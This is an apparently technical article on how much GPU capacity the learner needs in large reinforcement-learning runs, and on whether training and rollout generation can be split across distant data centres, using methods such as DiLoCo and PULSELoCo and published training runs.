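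### When the minimum sets the share

Let F be the smallest number of GPUs that can hold the learner, N the number in the whole run, and s the share the learner would have if both sides stayed busy. The learner's allocated share is roughly the larger of F/N and s. The minimum sets the share in runs with fewer than F/s GPUs, and throughput sets it in larger runs. If s is 20 per cent, as in Yao and He's run, F/N equals s when the run has five times as many GPUs as the smallest learner.

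The table gives that size in H200 machines, counting only the AdamW state. Real minimums are higher because activations need room too.

| Parameters | Smallest learner, all state on GPUs | Run size where throughput takes over | Smallest learner, averages offloaded | Run size where throughput takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 1 machine | 5 machines | 1 machine | 5 machines |
| 125 billion | 2 machines | 10 machines | 1 machine | 5 machines |
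| 800 billion | 12 machines | 60 machines | 6 machines | 30 machines |

In small runs, the learner can take most of the GPUs whatever the workload. One Prime Intellect example for a 120-billion-parameter model uses four learner machines and one rollout machine, so the learner has 80 per cent of the GPUs. Another trains a model of more than 100 billion parameters with one learner machine and one rollout machine. It fits the learner on one machine by using sign-SGD, offloading the whole training state and training on only 64 rollouts per update. The learner still has 50 per cent of the GPUs, and its share can't go lower unless the developer adds rollout machines. Patronus AI's adapter run also split its GPUs equally, for a model about seven times as large.

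Prime Intellect's GLM-5 run, with 28 machines, was close to the point where throughput, rather than model size, would set the size of the learner if the averages were offloaded. Chen and colleagues conclude in SemiAnalysis that efficiency depends mainly on matching the speeds of the learner and the fleet. Below the point where throughput sets its size, the learner can't shrink, so a developer can match the two speeds only by adding rollout GPUs.

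Beam's learner was far larger than this minimum. The AdamW state for 501 billion parameters is about 8 TB, which would fit on 57 GPUs with an H200's memory, or half a per cent of the run's GPUs. Reflection AI used 1,920 GPUs for the learner, so the amount of training work, not the size of the model, must have set the learner's 18 per cent share.

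## Whether the learner can be split between sites

A learner as large as Beam's probably holds many replicas. Beam's would have held 15 if each replica took 128 GPUs. Every replica needs a fast network, but the replicas may not all need to share one. If a developer can place them at different sites, no single site has to hold the whole learner.

### Traffic within a replica and between replicas

GPUs inside a replica exchange data in every layer, but separate replicas need only one exchange per update. In this arrangement, called data parallelism, each replica computes the gradient for some of the batch's rollouts. The replicas then add up these partial gradients to get the gradient of the whole batch, and all make the same change to their weights. Apart from rounding, the result is what one replica would have produced from the whole batch.

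A replica can process its rollouts over hundreds of passes, add each gradient to a running total and exchange only the total, a technique called gradient accumulation. The total has one number per weight whether it covers 100 rollouts or 10,000, so a larger batch adds computation but not traffic. Rollouts for one prompt can also go to different sites, since GRPO compares only their scores.

Some learners would need a new layout before they could be split. For example, Jaghouar and colleagues used FSDP to spread one set of weights over the GPUs in INTELLECT-2's learner. To split such a learner in two, a developer would give each site a complete copy of the weights, spread over that site's GPUs. For a model with 800 billion parameters trained with AdamW, each site would then need room for 12.8 TB of training state.

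A replica can also be split between two layers, which is called pipeline parallelism. One site runs the first half of the layers and sends its hidden states to the other site, which runs the rest and returns a signal of the same size during the backward pass. With Beam's dimensions, that is 10 KB per token each way, or 168 GB each way for the example batch of 16 million tokens. Beam's gradient is about 2 TB in 32-bit numbers, so for a batch of this size pipeline parallelism needs much less traffic than data parallelism. But a failure at either site stops both, and the sites must keep several sets of rollouts in progress so that neither waits for the other.

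Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes several projects that have split models between machines connected over the internet. The largest model it mentions being trained this way has 8 billion parameters and came from Pluralis Research, which compressed the data passing between layers by up to 100 times. That model is a hundredth the size of GLM-5, so there is little evidence that a single large replica can be split this way. Data parallelism has been used at much larger scales.

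### How long one exchange takes

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works out what data parallelism between sites would require for a very large pretraining run. The run uses 10 GW of power at 23 sites in the eastern half of the United States, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each token uses four trillion of them. Each batch has 1.1 billion tokens. Finishing the 1.8 million updates in 100 days leaves about 4.8 seconds per update.

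Epoch AI limits synchronization to 5 per cent of that time, or about a quarter of a second. Moving 144 TB of gradients, at two bytes per parameter, then requires links of 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second between neighbouring sites. Distance matters little because the signal takes only about 24 milliseconds to cross the network and does so once per update. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

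RL updates are much further apart. Prime Intellect trained GLM-5 with updates just under five minutes apart, and Yao and He's updates took 22 minutes. The gradient of an 800-billion-parameter model is 3.2 TB in 32-bit numbers. Two sites would need about 26 seconds to exchange it at 1 terabit per second, and a little over four minutes at 100 gigabits per second. Keeping the exchange to 5 per cent of a five-minute update would require a link of 1.7 terabits per second, about 3,500 times less than in Epoch AI's example.

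The table makes the same calculation for other runs, as if each had split its learner between two sites.

| Run | Gradient | Time between updates | One exchange at 100 gigabits per second | Exchange as a share of the time between updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, Prime Intellect | 3.2 TB | 5 min | 4.3 min | 85% |
| Qwen3 on Prime RL, Chen and colleagues | 0.94 TB | 4.4 min | 75 s | 29% |
| Qwen-CUA | 1.6 TB | 7 min | 2.1 min | 29% |
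| Yao and He | 0.5 TB | 22 min | 40 s | 3% |
| INTELLECT-2 | 0.13 TB | 2.7 min | 10 s | 6% |
| Epoch AI's pretraining example | 144 TB | 4.8 s | 3.2 hours | 240,000% |

INTELLECT-2's learner spent about 22 minutes on each batch, but it made eight updates in that time. If it had been split between sites, the sites would have needed to exchange data for every update.

The delay is smaller than the percentages when the learner already waits for rollouts. Yao and He's learner waited 331 seconds per update. A 40-second exchange would have fitted into that wait without delaying the next batch. The rollout fleet would have received each set of weights 40 seconds later, which adds a little staleness. At 10 gigabits per second, the exchange would have taken 400 seconds but lengthened each update by only about 5 per cent.

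Developers with their own fibre can send data much faster than 100 gigabits per second. In Epoch AI's plan, a single pair of fibres carries 51 terabits per second, enough to send the 3.2 TB gradient in half a second. Installing new cable costs about $53,000 per kilometre, so a 500 km connection would cost about $27 million before equipment, though existing fibre may be cheaper. For a large company, then, splitting an RL learner between a few data centres seems limited by cost and engineering effort rather than by physics.

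Data parallelism between sites also has some precedent in pretraining. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 km apart.

### How large a batch can RL use?

Exchanges may come less than five minutes apart in larger runs, because more learner GPUs finish a batch sooner unless the batch grows too. Beam's fleet generated about 41 rollouts per second, so an update every five minutes would have had about 12,000 rollouts to train on, while Chen and colleagues used at most 512 per update.

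Long rollouts, unlike short mathematics answers, limit how often the learner can update, because they become too stale to use if too many updates happen before they finish. Reflection AI reports that about 2 per cent of Beam's rollouts took longer than an hour, and that the tokens used in training were five updates old on average. If a run discards anything more than 16 updates old, as in two of Chen and colleagues' experiments, it can use hour-long rollouts only if updates are at least 3.75 minutes apart.

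A larger batch keeps exchanges rare, but only up to a point does it also make each update more useful. Any batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction for the weights, and averaging over more rollouts reduces the noise. While noise dominates, a batch twice as large needs half as many updates. Once the estimate is already good, more rollouts add little. The critical batch size marks the change between the two, and a common model of it is

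updates needed = K × (1 + B_crit / B)

where B is the batch size, B_crit is the critical batch size and K is the number of updates that an unlimited batch would need. At the critical batch size, a run needs 2K updates. Multiplying by B gives the total number of rollouts, K × (B + B_crit). A run at the critical batch size therefore uses twice as many rollouts as one with very small batches, and beyond that point most of the additional rollouts are wasted.

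Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement for RL in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on mathematics with GRPO and groups of eight, using the same hardware for every batch size. The table shows what each batch size needed to reach 77 per cent on AIME problems. The last column compares the estimated time to exchange the model's 0.12 TB gradient over a 10-gigabit link with the time between updates.

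| Rollouts per update | Updates | Total rollouts (thousands) | Hours | Minutes per update | Exchange at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102 | 13.6 | 4 | 40% |
| 1,024 | 120 | 123 | 11.9 | 6 | 27% |
| 2,048 | 60 | 123 | 9.5 | 10 | 17% |
| 4,096 | 30 | 123 | 8.8 | 18 | 9% |
| 8,192 | 15 | 123 | 8.4 | 34 | 5% |
| 16,384 | 12 | 197 | 14.7 | 73 | 2% |
| 32,768 | 6 | 197 | 14.0 | 140 | 1% |

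Raising the number of rollouts per update from 512 to 8,192 cut the number of updates, and so the number of exchanges, by a factor of 13. The total number of rollouts hardly changed, and the run finished sooner because the engines had more rollouts in progress at once. At 16,384 per update, the run needed 1.6 times as many rollouts in total as at 8,192. The true increase may be smaller, because Li and colleagues evaluated the model only at intervals. It had already reached 79.6 per cent at the evaluation they counted, so it probably passed the target earlier.

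Li and colleagues define the critical batch size as the smallest batch that needs at most twice the minimum number of updates. By that definition, the critical batch size in the table is 16,384 rollouts. It could be higher, since a batch larger than any in the test might need fewer than six updates.

These results depend on adjusting the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Li and colleagues raised it in proportion to the square root of the batch size. When they doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 without changing the learning rate, the run needed 100 updates instead of 60. The limit on batch size also varies between workloads. In a PPO test on a different model, training followed the pattern up to 2,048 rollouts but not at 4,096.

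Training on agent tasks may tolerate larger batches than training on mathematics, because long tasks give noisier gradients. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on this noise that grows in proportion to the length of the task, if the total reward stays between 0 and 1. The paper measures the noise directly only in small simulated control problems, where it rose with length. Its tests on language models compared GRPO with PPO, which handles noise better at small batch sizes. GRPO caught up with two versions of PPO at 256 and 1,024 rollouts on mathematics, but only at about 2,048 on tasks in a computer terminal. The terminal results come from a 4-billion-parameter model and one training run per setting, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

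The agentic runs described so far used between 64 and about 1,000 rollouts per update. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes using 4,096 rollouts per update for tasks with automatic checks, with 16 rollouts for each of 256 prompts. If agents behave at all like the model in Li and colleagues' test, many runs could use a batch several times larger with little loss.

### Several updates between exchanges

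DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, reduces traffic further by letting each learner make several updates alone. It works in rounds:

1. All learners start with the same weights.
2. Each learner makes H ordinary updates on its own data, usually with AdamW. After the first update, their weights start to differ.
3. Each learner subtracts its final weights from the starting weights. The result is its pseudo-gradient, a record of how far it moved and in which direction.
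4. The learners exchange and average their pseudo-gradients.
5. A second optimizer, the outer optimizer, applies the average to the starting weights. It has momentum, meaning that it also carries forward part of the movement from earlier rounds.
6. Every learner takes the new weights and begins the next round.

The pseudo-gradient is as large as an ordinary gradient, but the learners exchange it only once every H updates. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) adds that each learner keeps its inner optimizer's running averages from round to round, so the learners never send them between sites.

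Unlike data parallelism, DiLoCo changes the result of training, because averaging several separately trained sets of weights doesn't produce the weights one learner would have reached. Epoch AI's article on training over the internet reports that in pretraining, up to 500 local updates caused only a small loss in performance. The loss grows with the number of learners, and going from one to eight was equivalent to cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. A company that splits its learner between two or three data centres would probably lose less.

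Developers have used DiLoCo and its relatives in real pretraining runs. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, made 100 local updates per round, which took about 38 minutes, and then synchronized for seven minutes. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the pretraining of a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. *DiLoCoX* (2025), which targets models of more than 100 billion parameters, removes the pause for synchronization by averaging one round's pseudo-gradients while the learners work on the next round. *AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the number of local updates during the run and needed 27 per cent fewer synchronizations than DiLoCo. Its tests covered pretraining of a 215-million-parameter model and fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter one.

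RL can't use rounds of 100 or 500 updates in the same way, because the model generates its own training data. If all learners share one rollout fleet, the fleet has to run a common version of the weights, which is updated only at the end of each round. In a round of eight updates, the last one therefore uses rollouts from weights at least seven updates old. *Nemotron 3 Super* limits the fleet's lag to one update, as does Motif 3, which rules out rounds of eight local updates.

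A larger batch reduces traffic by the same amount without this problem. Eight local updates on 512 rollouts each and one update on 4,096 rollouts both need one exchange. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the single large update learns about as much per rollout, and it doesn't need an outer optimizer. DiLoCo is therefore mainly useful in RL when a run has already reached its critical batch size, or when its link is too slow even with the largest useful batch.

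### Sending only the changes that matter

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, tested DiLoCo in RL and made its exchanges much smaller. Their method, PULSELoCo, relies on RL's low learning rates, which leave most weights' 16-bit values unchanged after an update. The learner keeps 32-bit weights but usually computes with 16-bit copies, so a change too small to alter the 16-bit copy has no effect on the next forward pass.

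A weight has to change by roughly 1/256 of its size before its 16-bit value changes, which is about 0.00004 for a weight of 0.01. At the learning rate in the PULSELoCo tests, one update typically moves a weight by about 0.000001. A round of eight updates in the same direction would move it by 0.000008, so its 16-bit value would change only after about five rounds.

PULSELoCo modifies steps 3 and 4 of DiLoCo:

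1. Each learner computes its pseudo-gradient and adds whatever it held back in earlier rounds.
2. For every weight, it checks whether this total would change the weight's 16-bit value.
3. It sends the totals that would, in 32 bits, along with their positions.
4. It keeps all the others for the next round, so small changes build up instead of getting lost.
5. The learners average what they received, counting a missing value as zero, and the outer optimizer works as before.

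Miahi and Belilovsky compared PULSELoCo with DiLoCo and with ordinary data parallelism, which synchronizes at every update. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion on MATH, a set of competition problems. They ran each configuration for 400 updates with four learners, using three random seeds. DiLoCo stayed close to ordinary training in most settings. PULSELoCo sometimes learned more slowly at first, while small changes were still building up, but its final results matched DiLoCo's to within the variation between seeds on all four models.

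The learners sent between 3.6 and 5.2 per cent of their values per round. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this cut each learner's upload from 30.5 GB to 2.39 GB, including the positions of the values sent, and ordinary compression cut it further to 1.77 GB. That is 17 times less than DiLoCo and 138 times less than ordinary training, which would have made eight exchanges in the same period. The averaged result each learner receives can be larger than its upload, because it includes every position that any learner sent.

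The next table applies these ratios to an 800-billion-parameter model with updates five minutes apart. The percentages show how much longer training would take if the learner stopped for every exchange.

| Method | Sent per exchange | Time between exchanges | 1 terabit per second | 100 gigabits per second | 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 3.2 TB | 5 min | 9% | 85% | 853% |
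| The same with a batch eight times as large | 3.2 TB | 40 min | 1% | 11% | 107% |
| DiLoCo with eight local updates | 3.2 TB | 40 min | 1% | 11% | 107% |
| PULSELoCo with eight local updates | 0.19 TB | 40 min | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6% |

If PULSELoCo worked at this scale, two data centres could share a learner over a 10-gigabit connection, which Epoch AI gives as a typical speed for a company's internet link. Home connections would still be far too slow, because each exchange would take about seven hours at 60 megabits per second, a typical upload speed. Few homes could hold a replica anyway.

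The last row extrapolates a long way, from 7 billion parameters to 800 billion. Miahi and Belilovsky tested only single-turn mathematics with answers of at most 2,048 tokens, and they leave larger models and multi-turn agents to future work. Each run used four GPUs in one machine, so they calculated the traffic savings by counting bytes, without training across a real long-distance link.

The learners could also make only a few local updates per round. Eight was the most that worked reliably for the Qwen models, and the Llama model became unstable above four. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute this to staleness, since all their learners shared one fleet that received new weights only between rounds. They leave open whether updating the fleet differently would allow longer rounds. One possibility is to give each learner its own part of the fleet, running that learner's current weights, though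 this would tie that part to the learner's site.

The savings also depend on the optimizer and the learning rate. AdamW limits how far a weight can move in one update, which is why so many changes stay invisible. Miahi and Belilovsky warn that the result may not carry over to Muon, which Yao and He used. Larger batches need a higher learning rate, which makes more changes visible, so the savings from a larger batch and from PULSELoCo don't simply multiply.

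### Learners that don't wait for each other

In ordinary DiLoCo, every learner waits for the slowest one at the end of each round, and a failure at one site stops them all. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes this dependence. Each learner trains without pausing. A central program, the syncer, collects one fragment of the model at a time, which spreads the traffic evenly over the round. For each fragment, the syncer waits only until a minimum number of learners have reported, plus a short grace period. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more tokens, applies the outer optimizer and sends the new fragment back. A learner that was offline catches up from the fragments it missed.

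Google modelled how dividing training among several learners affects very large clusters in which each chip fails about once a year. With 2.4 million chips in one learner, the cluster would spend only 40 per cent of its time on useful work, even with software that continues on the remaining chips after a failure. With 16 learners, it would spend 86 per cent. The chip failures were simulated, and the experiments used only on the order of a thousand real chips. The experiments trained real models, with and without mixture-of-experts layers, and the results were comparable to those of ordinary data parallelism.

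*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The model performed as well on standard benchmarks as one trained in a single data centre, and its training used 236 times less bandwidth than synchronous training.

All of this work was on pretraining. Google also found that models pretrained this way respond normally to later post-training, but that doesn't show whether the learner can be split during RL. Anyone splitting it would have to choose which weights the fleet runs while the learners' weights diverge, and would face the same staleness that limited Miahi and Belilovsky to eight local updates. RL might also benefit more than pretraining from learners that don't wait for each other, because the supply of rollouts is uneven and the other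 learners could continue if one site's ran out.

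## Estimating how widely a run can be spread

Published tests of split learners in RL used small models on a single machine, so a cautious estimate puts the whole learner at one site. If that site has capacity P, measured in power, and the learner needs a share s of the run, then

largest run = P / s

If the learner's share is 50 per cent, the whole run can be twice as large as the learner's site. At 25 per cent it can be four times as large, and at Beam's 18 per cent about 5.6 times. A run reaches this limit only if the site holds only the learner and other sites have enough GPUs to keep it busy. If the learner's site has capacity P and the other sites can supply only Q, the run can't exceed P + Q, and part of the rollout fleet will run at the learner's site.

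### The procedure

1. Fix the boundary. The learner includes every computation that stays on its fast network, even a reference model or teacher that could run elsewhere. The total includes judges and teachers at other sites. If the same GPUs take turns generating and training, they all count as learner GPUs.
2. Pick the busy share. The best source is a pilot run with the same model, tasks and software. The next best is a published run on similar tasks, with its allocated share corrected for waiting.
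3. Adjust the share for discarded rollouts, rollout length and any extra passes in the learner.
4. Check the memory floor. If the smallest learner that can hold the model is a larger fraction of the planned run than the adjusted share, use that fraction.
5. Divide the site's capacity by the share. With mixed chips, use each side's power draw instead of its number of GPUs.

The third step is easiest using the ratio of the fleet's work to the learner's, (1 − s)/s. The largest run is the size of the learner's site multiplied by one plus this ratio, and each adjustment multiplies or divides the ratio. Suppose a developer plans a coding run and starts from Yao and He's busy share of 20 per cent, which gives a ratio of 4. In this run, better-matched tasks will cut discards from 26 to 10 per cent, the learner will recompute log-probabilities, and longer answers will eventually raise the fleet's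 time per rollout by half relative to the learner's.

| Change, applied in turn | Fleet's work per unit of learner's work | Learner's share | Largest run, relative to the learner's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.0 | 20% | 5.0 |
| Fewer discards | 3.3 | 23% | 4.3 |
| One more forward pass in the learner | 2.6 | 28% | 3.6 |
| Longer answers | 3.9 | 20% | 4.9 |

The three changes almost cancel out, but not at every point in the run. If answers lengthen only in the later stages, the learner needs 28 per cent of the GPUs until then. If a developer gave it only 20 per cent, the fleet would generate answers faster than the learner could train on them.

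Model size matters at the fourth step. For an 800-billion-parameter model with its optimizer averages in host memory, the smallest learner takes six H200 machines. In a run of 60 machines, that is 10 per cent of the total and does not change the estimate. In a run of 20, it is 30 per cent, and the run can be at most 3.3 times as large as the learner's site.

### A site of one gigawatt

Epoch AI equates 10 GW with about 3.7 million GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 racks, so a 1 GW site would hold about 370,000. The table shows the run such a site could support if it held only the learner.

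| Learner's share | Whole run | Rollout fleet at other sites | GPUs in that fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 5.6 GW | 4.6 GW | 1.7 million |
| 25% | 4 GW | 3 GW | 1.1 million |
| 50% | 2 GW | 1 GW | 370,000 |

Errors in the share matter most when the share is small. If the true share is 22 per cent instead of 18, the largest run shrinks from 5.6 to 4.5 GW. If it is 54 per cent instead of 50, the largest run shrinks only from 2 to 1.9 GW.

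The table gives the hardware that could take part, which may be more than one model can use. Beam's 8,576 rollout GPUs generated about 41 rollouts per second. At the same rate per GPU, 1.7 million GPUs would generate about 8,000 per second. Hour-long rollouts under a staleness limit of 16 require 3.75 minutes between updates, and in that time the GPUs would generate 1.8 million rollouts. Li and colleagues found that rollouts beyond about 16,000 per update were mostly wasted for a 30-billion-parameter model, so a run this large makes sense only for a much bigger model. A model with four trillion active parameters, as in Epoch AI's pretraining example, would generate rollouts about 170 times more slowly than Beam, so the same GPUs would generate about 10,000 per update.

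### Learners at more than one site

If K sites of equal capacity share the learner, the limit rises to K × P / s, minus whatever the learner loses by stopping to exchange gradients. Each site needs a whole replica. Beam's learner has an estimated 15 replicas, so it could be spread over up to 15 sites, each with about 1.2 per cent of the run's GPUs.

The next table is for a learner split across two 1 GW sites. It uses the earlier example of an 800-billion-parameter model updated every five minutes. In that example, the exchange between sites adds 5 per cent to the learner's time over a 1.7-terabit link and 85 per cent over a 100-gigabit link.

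| Learner's share before exchanges | One site | Two sites, 1.7-terabit link | Two sites, 100-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 5.6 GW | 10.7 GW | 6.9 GW |
| 25% | 4 GW | 7.7 GW | 5.2 GW |
| 50% | 2 GW | 3.9 GW | 3.1 GW |
| Training speed, relative to one site | 1 | 1.9 | 1.1 |

Over the slower link, a run with a 25 per cent share grows by 1.2 GW but trains only about 8 per cent faster, because both halves of the learner spend nearly half their time waiting. Exchanging data less often, through larger batches or PULSELoCo, would recover most of the lost time.

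Epoch AI lists 23 American gas power plants with between 300 and 800 MW of spare capacity each, and 10 GW in total. A learner at the largest plant would support a 3.2 GW run if it took 25 per cent of the run's power. In a run that used all 10 GW, the learner would fill about six average-sized plants at that share, or 12 at 50 per cent. Only those plants would need very fast links to one another, whereas Epoch AI's pretraining plan needs such links along the whole chain of 23.

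### Mistakes that change the answer

Using the FLOP share, or counting idle learner GPUs as necessary, makes the limit too low. Applying a share from single-turn mathematics to tool use, or overlooking a teacher that runs in the learner, makes it too high. The table's examples come from runs and workloads described earlier, and the last one adds a teacher's forward pass to Yao and He's learner.

| Mistake | How it appears | Limit with the mistake | Corrected limit |
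|---|---|---|---|
| Using the FLOP share to plan power | The share is near 75 or 80 per cent for any model or chip | 1.2× | 5.0× |
| Counting idle learner GPUs | The learner waits for much of each update, and adding rollout GPUs speeds up the run | 2.0× | 4.8× |
| Applying a single-turn share to tool use | Finished rollouts pile up and go stale because the learner can't keep up | 6.7× | 2.4× |
| Leaving out a teacher in the learner | Updates take longer than the number of trained tokens predicts | 5.0× | 4.2× |

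Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, also makes the FLOP argument in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, where he calls it a myth that RL needs far more arithmetic for generation than for training. He argues that, in theory, the fleet should need only a third as many GPUs as the learner, in line with their arithmetic. A 1 GW site could then support only 1.3 GW in total. Cassano blames slow open-source engines for the gap between theory and practice, but memory limits decoding even on fast engines, and the replay speed of Yao and He's engines implied a learner share of only 28 per cent.

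Single-turn shares are misleading for agents because agents read so much input. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the tokens that engines processed in two simple agent tasks. Input made up 77 per cent of the tokens in a grid game and 86 per cent in ALFWorld.

Teachers are easy to overlook in a list of a run's hardware because they may not be separate models. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a short hint into a rollout at the point where the model made a mistake, such as a list of the available tools after a call to one that doesn't exist. The same model, reading the hint, acts as the teacher, and training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards the teacher's. Each hinted turn needs another forward pass over the text before it. Cursor corrected only selected turns, so the additional work was probably well below the full pass in the table.

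A judge at another site has the opposite effect. If a run has 20 learner GPUs, 80 rollout GPUs and 25 judge GPUs, the learner's share is 16 per cent instead of 20, and the run can be 6.25 times as large as the learner's site. But the additional GPUs score rollouts, so the run doesn't train any faster than its learner allows.

### Runs that did spread their rollouts

Cursor's Composer 2, a coding model built on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, is a commercial test of the idea. Cassano says in the interview that the run used four clusters, with one doing all of the training and smaller ones around the world generating rollouts. Fireworks AI, the company that ran the engines, quotes him elsewhere as saying "3 (sometimes 4)" clusters, and the *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives three regions for GPUs and four for the CPUs that ran the sandboxes. Cassano says Cursor spread the run because very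 large single clusters are hard to find. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI adds that a cluster twice the size of theirs would have been much harder to find.

Cursor hasn't published how many GPUs it used for training and for generation, but Dzhulgakov gives a rough illustration. The usual plan uses a third of one big cluster for training and two thirds for generation. A faster engine might save a third of the whole cluster, and half of what remains could then move to another region. The learner's share would rise from 33 to 50 per cent, and the limit would fall from three times the size of the learner's site to twice its size. A developer who assumed the 20 per cent share from Yao and He's coding run would have expected a limit of five times. If Dzhulgakov's proportions are close to those of the real run, estimates taken from someone else's run can be wrong by a factor of two or more.

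Composer 2 was probably still below its limit. When usage was low, Cursor moved GPUs from its production service to rollouts, which Cassano says sped up training. More rollout GPUs can speed up a run only if the learner has time to spare. According to the technical report, Cursor also used slower, more precise arithmetic in the backward pass because that pass wasn't the bottleneck.

The run depended on sending only the changes to the weights, because a full copy is about 1 TB and training steps took five to 15 minutes. In Fireworks AI's example, the changes between consecutive versions average 20.3 GiB, or 2 per cent of the checkpoint. A 10-gigabit-per-second link carries that in about 17 seconds, while the full copy would take nearly 15 minutes, about as long as the longest steps. The learner still uploads a full copy from time to time, so an engine that joins late can load the latest one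 and apply the changes since then. According to Dzhulgakov, the engines pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load each new version.

Changes may not always be this small. *Taking Reinforcement Learning Cross Datacenter* (Jiang, 2026) leaves open whether they stay small under Muon, as do Miahi and Belilovsky. Formats in which a group of weights shares one scale also need care, because any change to that scale must be sent to the engines along with the changed weights. Larger updates wouldn't change the learner's share, but they would make rollouts from distant sites staler.

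Gao and colleagues measured the gain from running rollouts on GPUs borrowed from the clusters that serve users. Companies size these clusters for peak demand, so many of the GPUs are idle most of the time. When they replayed a day of production traffic on eight GPUs, average use was 19 per cent of computing capacity and 14 per cent of memory. Their system keeps a serving model and a rollout model on the same GPU and always gives user requests priority. When requests surge, it halves the memory reserved for rollouts and moves the interrupted rollouts to other GPUs.

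In their larger test, a 32-billion-parameter model had 32 GPUs for training and 16 for rollouts, plus up to 64 borrowed from a separate serving cluster over a 200-gigabit link. Borrowing raised throughput by an average factor of 1.46 with GRPO and by a factor of 3.3 with DAPO, which keeps generating until enough groups have mixed rewards. The learner must therefore have been able to finish its work in less than a third of the original DAPO update. Before borrowing, the learner had 67 per cent of the GPUs but accounted for at most about 38 per cent of the busy GPU time, if training and rollouts ran at the same time. Correcting for the learner's idle time allows a run at least 2.7 times as large as the learner, instead of the 1.5 times that the GPU counts suggest. The expanded run had up to 3.5 times as many GPUs as the learner.

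Each of those borrowed GPUs adds less than a dedicated one. In one test, 16 of them made rollouts 1.69 times as fast. If the test used the smaller, 8-billion-parameter model, as the number suggests, there were already eight dedicated rollout GPUs, so the borrowed ones added about as much as five or six more dedicated GPUs. Long rollouts that more GPUs can't shorten may explain part of the shortfall.

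Borrowing is most useful when the fleet's work varies from one update to the next. In another DAPO run, the fleet generated up to 5.7 times the requested batch to find enough useful groups. With Yao and He's figure for compute per rollout, the learner's share of such an update would fall from 25 to about 6 per cent. Much of a fleet built for that peak would sit idle the rest of the time, but a company that can borrow GPUs needs the extra ones only during the peak.

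*RL Post-Training on Macs* (Miahi) shows the limit on a very small scale. Fourteen Apple computers in four countries generated rollouts for an 8.3-billion-parameter model, and a single Nvidia B200 trained it. On most steps, the B200 waited for data for less than two of about 140 seconds. The model's accuracy on held-out biomedical questions rose from 29 to 63 per cent. Miahi stopped at 14 machines because they already kept the B200 busy, and suggests that thousands could join. Adding them wouldn't make the B200 train any faster. About half of each batch was rollouts the learner had already used, so roughly 13 more machines with the same output could have replaced these with new ones. Using more machines than that would require a larger learner.

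### Will the learner's share keep falling?

Prime Intellect expects runs to become easier to spread. Jaghouar and colleagues expect longer reasoning, as well as harder tasks, to increase generation's share of the compute. If INTELLECT-2's ratio of training to generation compute moved from about 1:4 to 1:10, a run could be 11 times as large as the learner's site. They also favour training methods that use more generation, such as VinePPO, which estimates the value of an unfinished answer by generating many continuations from it instead of training a value model. Filtering tasks by the model's own results would also increase generation's share. Because generation needs less memory than training, more kinds of machines could contribute.

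The learner's share can also rise. Faster engines raise it, as in Dzhulgakov's example, and developers can give the model harder tasks as it improves. Cursor says that Composer came to solve most of its training problems during RL, so for version 2.5 the company selected and created harder ones throughout the run. INTELLECT-2's learner had about 20 per cent of the hardware in May 2025, and Beam's had 18 per cent of the GPUs in November 2026, so the share hasn't clearly fallen between the earliest and latest of these runs.

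Even with a low share, a company may choose one site because it is simpler to run. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses where they can get them and to spread out mainly at scales above 10 GW. Links between sites add points of failure, each site needs its own permits and skilled workers, and a single campus can run any future training method, including ones that need constant communication. But requests for more than 200 MW of grid power take over 55 months to process in the United States, and utilities are wary of building for one very large customer that might go bankrupt.

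Epoch AI chose pretraining as the hardest case, and some of these objections are weaker for RL. During Composer 2's training, the inference and sandbox services had partial or complete outages many times without stopping the training job. If a rollout site fails, the run loses some data, while a failure in a tightly coupled learner can stop the whole run. Rollout sites may also suit power contracts that require customers to cut their use at peak hours, since the learner can keep training for a while on rollouts already in the buffer.

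Cursor has since turned to a much larger site. Announcing a partnership with SpaceX, it said that a shortage of compute had held back its training and that it would use xAI's Colossus data centre. According to the Composer 2.5 post, the next model will use ten times as much total compute and draw on Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of a million H100s. But Cursor is training that model from scratch, so much of the work is pretraining, which has no rollout machines that could be placed at other sites.
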